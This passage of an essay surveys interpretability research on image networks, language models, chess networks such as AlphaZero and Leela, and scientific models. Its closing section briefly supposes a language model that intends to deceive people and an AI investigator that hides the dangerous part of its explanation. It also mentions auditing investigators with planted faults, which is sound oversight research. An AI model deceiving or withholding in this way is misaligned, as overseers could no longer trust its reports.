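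The essay's main experiment is on InceptionV1. Cammarata attributes the confusing units in the network's later layers to flaws in its architecture, and says weak tools made them look even more confusing. After architectural changes that engineers had introduced to help deep layers learn, 99 to 100% of the units in the last layer were easy to interpret, with the same model size and training data.

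Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Units in the smaller networks covered broader categories, such as all cars, while larger networks had separate units for different kinds of car. If superposition were right, the smaller networks should have packed more unrelated things into each unit.

The evidence for language models is less complete. From preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of units have one main job, counting a unit's positive and negative activations separately. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. Some units seem to have unrelated jobs because their jobs expanded during training. One unit first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Other units seem to have unrelated jobs because of the tools used to study them.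 A unit for the *Titanic* looked this way because the tool examined only the words before each activation, while the unit was often detecting that "boat" came next.

Cammarata calls all this a working hypothesis. The percentages depend on how many weak activations one counts and what one treats as a single job. Goodfire also sells interpretability, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that its chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. On the other hand, people seldom lightly reject evidence they helped to find, as Cammarata is doing.

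*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a reply posted on the forum LessWrong, describes the work as careful and summarises a companion study from Goodfire, in which removing the weakest 92% of unit activations raised a model's error by only 2.9%. So only a small share of the units matter much at any moment. But nobody outside the leading companies can tell whether the findings apply to those companies' models. The reply also recalls that people originally wanted interpretability to explain and anticipate unexpected behaviour in new situations.

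The choice of dataset matters because a unit's apparent meaning can change from one dataset to the next, as it did in BERT. A unit that does one thing on ordinary text might do another on the unusual text that triggers a dangerous behaviour. Arbitrary mixtures of BERT's units also seemed about as meaningful as single units, so a convincing label is weak evidence that the network uses a unit in that way. Cammarata's results on InceptionV1 are harder to dismiss, because changing the architecture while keeping the same training data made the units much easier to interpret.

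If Cammarata is right, researchers with full access spent years on the wrong problem because of poor tools and a mistaken theory. That would support the methods explanation and weaken the complexity explanation, since much of the apparent complexity would have come from the researchers' methods. But a list of what every unit responds to doesn't explain how the units work together. Jonas and Kording knew exactly how every transistor in their chip worked, and the standard analyses still didn't lead them to its adder.

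### How the test came out

Access has made experiments much faster. In March 2025, researchers found evidence that one model planned its rhymes. Fourteen months later, researchers using a different method found such evidence in a newer model. Google DeepMind's team took up sparse autoencoders, tested them and cut back its work on them within about two years. In neuroscience, about twenty years passed between the theory of the ring of neurons that tracks a fly's heading and the first recording of that ring.

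Full access has made experiments faster, but it hasn't produced complete explanations of leading models, or even of a network with 432 parameters. The access explanation predicts more success than this, though how much more depends on how long a science should take once it has perfect data. Suppose the chance of seeing only partial success after ten years is 0.4 under the access explanation and 0.7 under each of the other two. Updating the probabilities based on slow neuroscience alone then lowers the access explanation from 0.32 to 0.21, and raises the methods explanation from 0.32 to 0.37 and the complexity explanation from 0.36 to 0.42. Someone who thinks ten years is too short for any science would set the three chances nearly equal, and the probabilities would hardly change.

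Researchers can't tell from this result whether the methods or the model's complexity explains the partial success, because they have no independent way to know whether a short description of Claude exists. Cammarata's essay is evidence that better methods would help, while Hendrycks and Hiscott would expect success to remain partial indefinitely.

### From language models back to brains

The argument from slow neuroscience uses the difficulty of understanding brains as evidence about artificial networks. In a 2026 keynote at Cosyne, a computational neuroscience conference in Lisbon, Olah argued in the other direction, that anyone who can't explain language models, which are easier to study, probably can't explain brains. Olah asked the audience to help explain the models for this reason, and because brains and language models both have neurons. *What's going on in computational neuroscience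 nowadays?*, by an attendee, describes the talk, which Olah asked the organisers not to post.

The attendee, a neuroscientist, agreed that researchers can freeze and reset a language model and run far more tests on it than any graduate student could run on a mouse. The attendee also agreed that brains and artificial networks are difficult to understand for a similar reason, since both tend to spread their representations over many neurons. The attendee answered "maybe" when asked whether a neuroscientist could understand a chatbot after the failures with Lazebnik's radio and the microprocessor.

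The audience was less receptive. It applauded an openly hostile question, and some people joked about the talk in the conference chat. The attendee thought Olah had misjudged what the listeners wanted. Many scientists who are mainly interested in intelligence have already moved to AI, and those who remain in neuroscience often want to understand animals, so they might not care much about a language model even if it were easier to explain. Olah also said that people had only two or three years to influence how AI turns out, which is a short time for anyone starting in a new field.

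Olah's inference holds only if brains are at least as hard to understand as language models in every way that matters. Brains are clearly harder to observe and experiment on. But brain regions are in much the same place across people, and neuroscientists can often guess what a circuit is for from an animal's needs, as with the fly's sense of direction. If researchers fail to understand language models because they lack concepts for any large system that learns, that would suggest neuroscience faces the same problem, but researchers would learn little about brains if the cause is that training scatters functions unpredictably through the network.

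Success in explaining a language model would also carry over only partly to neuroscience. It would show that people can understand a large learned system, and it might supply ideas about brains, but neuroscientists would still have to test them with electrodes and optical methods.

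## From human-level to superhuman networks

The argument's third premise is that a network doesn't become easier to understand when it exceeds human ability. Neuroscientists can't test this directly, because they study brains that are like their own or simpler. Someone who studies how people recognise faces can recognise faces themselves, which helps them guess what a circuit is for. Researchers don't have that help when a network does something no person can do.

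### What could make such a network harder

Size and ability are separate, though the most capable networks are often very large. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic, and engineers understand it completely. The best chess networks are thousands of times smaller than the largest language models.

A superhuman network might also use concepts that people don't have. A doctor in 1850 could not have labelled a unit that responds to viral infections, because nobody had discovered viruses. That doctor could have learned the concept, though, given enough examples and a good teacher.

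Even if every concept is familiar, the reasoning may be too long or complicated for anyone to follow. Endgame tablebases, which list perfect play for chess positions with up to seven pieces, include a forced checkmate that takes 549 moves. A computer can confirm each move, but many look aimless even to grandmasters. A researcher at a leading AI company, interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), expects that AI may one day achieve things people couldn't understand even if it tried to explain them, just as a 10-year-old couldn't understand how a language model works.

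More computing power helps with a superhuman network's size, and teaching may help people understand concepts that are new to them. If people can't follow the network's reasoning, they may have to rely on results that only machines have checked.

### Human concepts inside AlphaZero

AlphaZero is a good place to look for unfamiliar concepts because it learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. It combines a network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search program, which uses the network to explore possible continuations. It plays at a superhuman level only when the two work together.

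McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for human chess concepts in AlphaZero's network. Many of the concepts, such as king safety and how freely the pieces can move, came from Stockfish 8, a chess program whose evaluation rules people wrote by hand. The researchers wrote another 116 themselves, such as whether a player can capture the opponent's queen. For each concept and layer, they trained a linear probe on up to 100,000 positions from human games and scored it on new ones using R², where 1 is perfect.

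Probes could read many of the concepts. For Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position, R² exceeded 0.75 after ten of the network's 20 layers. Many concepts were easier to read from the network's activations than from the raw board, so the network had partly computed them. A second training run gave very similar results.

McGrath and colleagues examined the positions where the probes' predicted evaluation differed most from Stockfish's. In all 12 where the prediction was more favourable to White, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation rules can leave out such captures because its search handles them separately, whereas AlphaZero's network has to account for some of them. The apparent difference in how the two systems evaluate chess positions was therefore partly a difference in how they divide the work between evaluation and search.

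But these probes could find only the concepts that people had thought to look for, and they could barely detect some of those, mostly ones about pawns. Even if a probe detects a concept, the network may not use it.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for concepts that people did not already have. They did this in three steps:

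1. They looked for patterns of activation that distinguish the line of play AlphaZero prefers from inferior lines.
2. They kept a pattern only if examples of it helped another network, which lacked the concept, to choose better moves.
3. They tried to rebuild each pattern from the activations that occur in human games and from those that occur in AlphaZero's own games. They kept it only if AlphaZero's games gave the smaller error.

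Four grandmasters, including former world champions, then tried to find AlphaZero's move in puzzles based on these concepts. They next studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's analysis, and finally attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. Converted from percentages to numbers of puzzles, the results were:

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct on new puzzles afterwards |
|---|---|---|
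| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 52 (46%) |

In one puzzle, AlphaZero planned to advance a pawn near its own king to gain space and open lines for an attack. Players usually avoid such advances because they expose the king. The grandmaster who saw this plan called it "not natural" but could follow the reasoning. On that concept, the grandmaster found none of four moves before studying and two of four afterwards.

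This study is the best direct evidence that people can learn something new from the internals of a superhuman system, but it was small, and every grandmaster saw AlphaZero's analysis, so we can't tell how much they would have improved through practice alone. They may also have learned a general lesson, such as to distrust the obvious move. And because Schut and colleagues discarded concepts that another network couldn't learn, their results show only that some of AlphaZero's unfamiliar concepts are teachable.

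The final stage tested understanding by prediction. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes the same kind of test for any superhuman concept. The system would teach a person the concept with examples and quizzes, and the person would then have to recognise it in new cases.

### Look-ahead in Leela

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues asked whether Leela's network looks ahead to future moves even without the search program, in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). The network has 109 million parameters, about as many as GPT-2 small, and keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares.

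The researchers used 22,500 chess puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker version did not. In each, the best line has at least three moves: the player's, the opponent's reply and the player's next move. They changed a detail of the position, such as adding a piece, and ran Leela on the altered version. They then copied activations from that run into the run on the original position, one square at a time. Copying the activations for the square where the third move would land had an unusually large effect. In one layer, it lowered the chance of the right first move by an average equivalent to a fall from 50% to 13%.

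They also found an attention head that often carries information from that square back to the square where the first move lands. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting this one connection out of about 1.5 million to zero had an effect at least as large as a fall from 50% to 18%. A probe could read the third move from the network's activations with 92% accuracy. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) later found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and consider several lines of play.

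So interpretability researchers can recover part of a method that a very strong chess network shares with human players. But knowing this method isn't enough to predict the network's moves. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) reports 8,648 puzzles in which one of Leela's middle layers favoured the right move but the final output did not. The look-ahead was working normally in these puzzles. In 97% of them, the network's estimate of who was winning also favoured the right move over the one it chose.

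The right moves were often sacrifices, and Leela usually replaced them with quieter ones. Sandmann and colleagues found that Leela's last layers increasingly favour safe play. When they adjusted the activations to counter this preference, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles. Jenner had argued that someone who roughly knows how AlphaZero works can predict that it will win. Predicting its mistakes requires knowing about other mechanisms that can override the main one.

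*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin et al., 2026) traces one such mistake in a newer Leela network. White could checkmate at once by capturing a pawn with the queen, but the network gave this move a probability of 28.8% and preferred a pawn capture, at 35.8%. Removing another white pawn, irrelevant to the checkmate, raised the probability of the right move to 91.7%. Leaving that pawn on the board but switching off the feature that detects it raised the probability to 90.6%. The traced features suggest that the network gave too much weight to defence.

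This is a convincing explanation of one fault in one position. Three chess players also rated how consistently the features responded to the same thing, and gave one type of feature an average of 4.15 out of 5, compared with 2.05 for single units. The low score for single units contrasts with Cammarata's view that most units are already readable. But Lin and colleagues couldn't interpret every feature, and they don't know whether the cause is the network, their method or people's limited understanding of the board.

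### What chess leaves untested

Chess has fixed rules, both players see the whole board, and a strong engine can usually determine whether a move is good. Players have also spent centuries naming its concepts, so researchers had plenty of labels to try. Leela's design ties much of its information to particular squares, which helps researchers know where to look. A language model that helps with science or business lacks all these advantages. Chess training also doesn't reward a network for hiding anything from the people studying it.

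The networks in these studies are not clearly superhuman when they play without search. Leela's network alone is rated above 2600 on the chess website Lichess. That rating is very high, but not beyond the best human players. Much of the full system's extra strength comes from a search program that people wrote and can read, although nobody could follow everything it does in a game.

Scientific models are a harder test of unfamiliar concepts because they do tasks that nobody could do unaided. AI weather models now rival conventional physics-based forecasts, according to *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model* (2026), and the European weather centre put one into operation in February 2025. The paper studies how GraphCast, another AI weather model, represents tropical cyclones. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025)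 also reports recognisable physical features inside GraphCast.

Results in biology have been mixed. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) examined two models trained on gene activity in single cells. Between 29% and 59% of their features matched entries in databases of known biology, but the models seemed to contain little information about which genes control which. Even with data from several tissues, a test of this succeeded for only 5 of 48 transcription factors, which are proteins that turn genes on or off.

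The unmatched features might represent undiscovered biology or accidental patterns in the data, or they might be artifacts of the autoencoder. Finding out which takes an experiment, whereas in chess an engine could help to decide. *From Observation to Insight* (2026) similarly argues that interpretability explains the model, not the world, so a feature that no expert recognises could be a mistake the model has learned.

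Sometimes researchers can test a discovery without fully understanding the network. Goodfire studied a model that detects Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA in blood, and found that patterns in the fragments were informative. The company used these patterns to build a simple classifier that people can read. It reports that this classifier generalised better to an independent group of patients than previously published kinds of biomarker. Goodfire was assessing its own method, but other laboratories can test the classifier on new patients.

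### A curve that falls, rises and falls again

In *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* (2019), Evan Hubinger described a curve that Olah used to predict how interpretability would change as models improve.

| Ability of the model | How easy it is to interpret | Proposed reason |
|---|---|---|
| Very simple, such as a straight line fitted to data | Easy | Each number has a plain meaning |
| Better, but well below human level | Hard | The model has too little capacity for the right concepts and uses confused ones |
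| Near human level | Easier again | Its concepts are crisp and resemble people's |
| Well beyond human level | Increasingly hard | Its concepts are still crisp but alien |

Olah's evidence for the rise was that InceptionV1 is easier to interpret than AlexNet, an older and less accurate image network, but the final fall was a guess. In the comments on *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, Olah called Hubinger's account pretty accurate and speculated about AlphaGo Zero, a superhuman Go program. Olah expected it to have concepts that human players lack but could understand with effort, and that this effort would grow as systems moved further beyond people.

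Schut and colleagues' results fit this guess well, since grandmasters learned some of AlphaZero's unfamiliar concepts but still missed more than half of the new puzzles. McGrath and colleagues also found that after about 100,000 training steps, Stockfish's measure of the balance of pieces became harder to read from AlphaZero's later layers, which suggests that AlphaZero had come to value pieces differently. But Stockfish's overall evaluation stayed readable, so AlphaZero did not drift away from human concepts in general.

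In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) probed a 270-million-parameter chess network for six human concepts, such as control of the centre. Probe accuracy reached 85% in the early layers but fell to between 50% and 65% in the deep layers, which they describe as increasingly alien.

Another explanation is that the deep layers no longer used those concepts. McGrath and colleagues saw similar falls in AlphaZero and suggested that the network might use a concept in an intermediate step and then discard it, or encode it in a way that a linear probe can't read. The result also compares layers within one network rather than networks of different capability, so it is weak evidence about the curve.

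Cammarata's more recent findings cast doubt on the explanation for the first fall, because smaller image networks had coarser concepts but not confused ones. Cammarata also reports that language models with up to trillions of parameters have mostly readable units, so size alone may not cause the final fall.

Daniel Filan raised a more basic objection in a review posted under Hubinger's essay. Researchers may be unable to recover a network's concepts from its parts, even if people would find those concepts easy. Human brains, for example, contain human concepts by definition, but neuroscientists still can't read most of them from neurons and chemicals. If Filan is right, the curve describes only one of the difficulties, and a network at the curve's peak could still be as hard to interpret as a brain.

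### Whether networks and brains converge

The curve's final fall is less likely if the Platonic Representation Hypothesis is right and extends to brains, because a superhuman network's concepts should then be partly familiar to humans.

Minyoung Huh and colleagues, who proposed the hypothesis in 2024, compared networks by checking which items each one treats as similar. For example, they might give a vision network a set of pictures and a language model the captions. If two of a picture's ten nearest neighbours in the vision network are also among its caption's ten nearest in the language model, the two networks score 0.2 on that item. Huh and colleagues found that better language models agreed more with vision networks. But the highest average score was only about 0.16 out of 1, and they left open whether this reflects weak agreement or strong agreement obscured by noise.

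The networks also learned from text and pictures that people had made or chosen, so they might agree because they share human data, not because they have found the best way to represent the world. AlphaZero had no human games to copy, yet it acquired many concepts that human players use, and did so in much the same way in two training runs. This suggests that it learned some of these concepts because they are useful for playing chess well. But both runs used the same design and the same rules, and most subjects are less tightly defined than chess.

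The comparison with brains is less encouraging, because highly accurate vision networks tend to match the visual cortex less well than less accurate ones do, as Mineault's figures showed earlier. The curve would predict this, but the networks' training task may be responsible instead.

Superhuman networks might also converge on concepts that people don't share. Then an explanation of one network would help explain the next, but the concepts would be no easier for people to learn. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) argues that researchers should look directly for stable representations that affect a model's behaviour and fit no human category. Many current methods start from human labels, so they would tend to find familiar concepts even if most of a network's concepts were unfamiliar.

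### AI systems as investigators

Hubinger thinks the final fall in the curve is an artefact of relying on a human overseer. If AI systems helped the overseer, interpretability might keep improving or plateau at a high level. Neuroscience had no comparable help for most of its history. Even now, an AI agent that designs an experiment on mice has to wait for someone to run it, whereas an agent studying a network can run the experiment itself, on many copies at once.

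In 2023, the OpenAI project that Cammarata started used GPT-4 to write an explanation for each of the 307,200 units in GPT-2 XL, an older and smaller language model. A person who spent five minutes on each unit would need about 13 working years to do the same. The researchers scored each explanation by how well GPT-4 could use it to predict the unit's activations. Only about 1,000 explanations, or 0.3%, scored at least 0.8, where 1 is perfect.

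A low score may mean that the unit has no simple meaning or that GPT-4 described it badly. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) identifies this ambiguity in work on a network that predicts protein structures. It also tests a way of choosing which features are worth explaining. The method cut the number of features evaluated per interpretable feature found by a factor of about 4.4, but it missed nearly half of the interpretable features. The missed features could matter a great deal when looking for a rare fault.

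Automation also works less well on unfamiliar material. Lin and colleagues found that language models struggled to label Leela's features reliably, even when given the position and the squares where each feature was active. They suggest that agents that investigate more actively might do better. Agents have already had some success in finding goals that experimenters planted in language models, but those were goals that people could understand and had written down.

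### Checking explanations that people can't judge

If an AI investigator says that a feature detects an exposed king, a chess player can look at examples and agree or disagree. If the investigator describes a concept that no player has, people can't judge the description by reading it, but they can test its predictions. Suppose the investigator claims that a feature is active only when White can force the win of a pawn within ten moves. Someone who can't see how to win the pawn can run a chess engine on 1,000 new positions and count how often the claim holds. They can also change the feature's activation and check whether the network's move changes as the investigator predicted.

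Such tests are easiest when investigators can check a claim against something other than their own judgment. For example, they can use a chess engine to check a claim about pawns, or a trial with new patients to check a biomarker. It is much harder to test a claim that a language model intends to deceive people, but only in circumstances that have not yet occurred.

A second AI system could check the first one's explanation of a network, but their agreement is weak evidence if both learned from the same data and make the same mistakes. An AI investigator with its own goals might also give an explanation that is accurate on every test but leaves out the dangerous part. Researchers can reduce this risk by giving the investigator networks with planted faults, without revealing which networks have them. This measures how often it finds the kinds of fault that people know how to plant, but not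 how often it misses faults that people haven't thought of, or whether it would report honestly when it knows that nobody has the answer.
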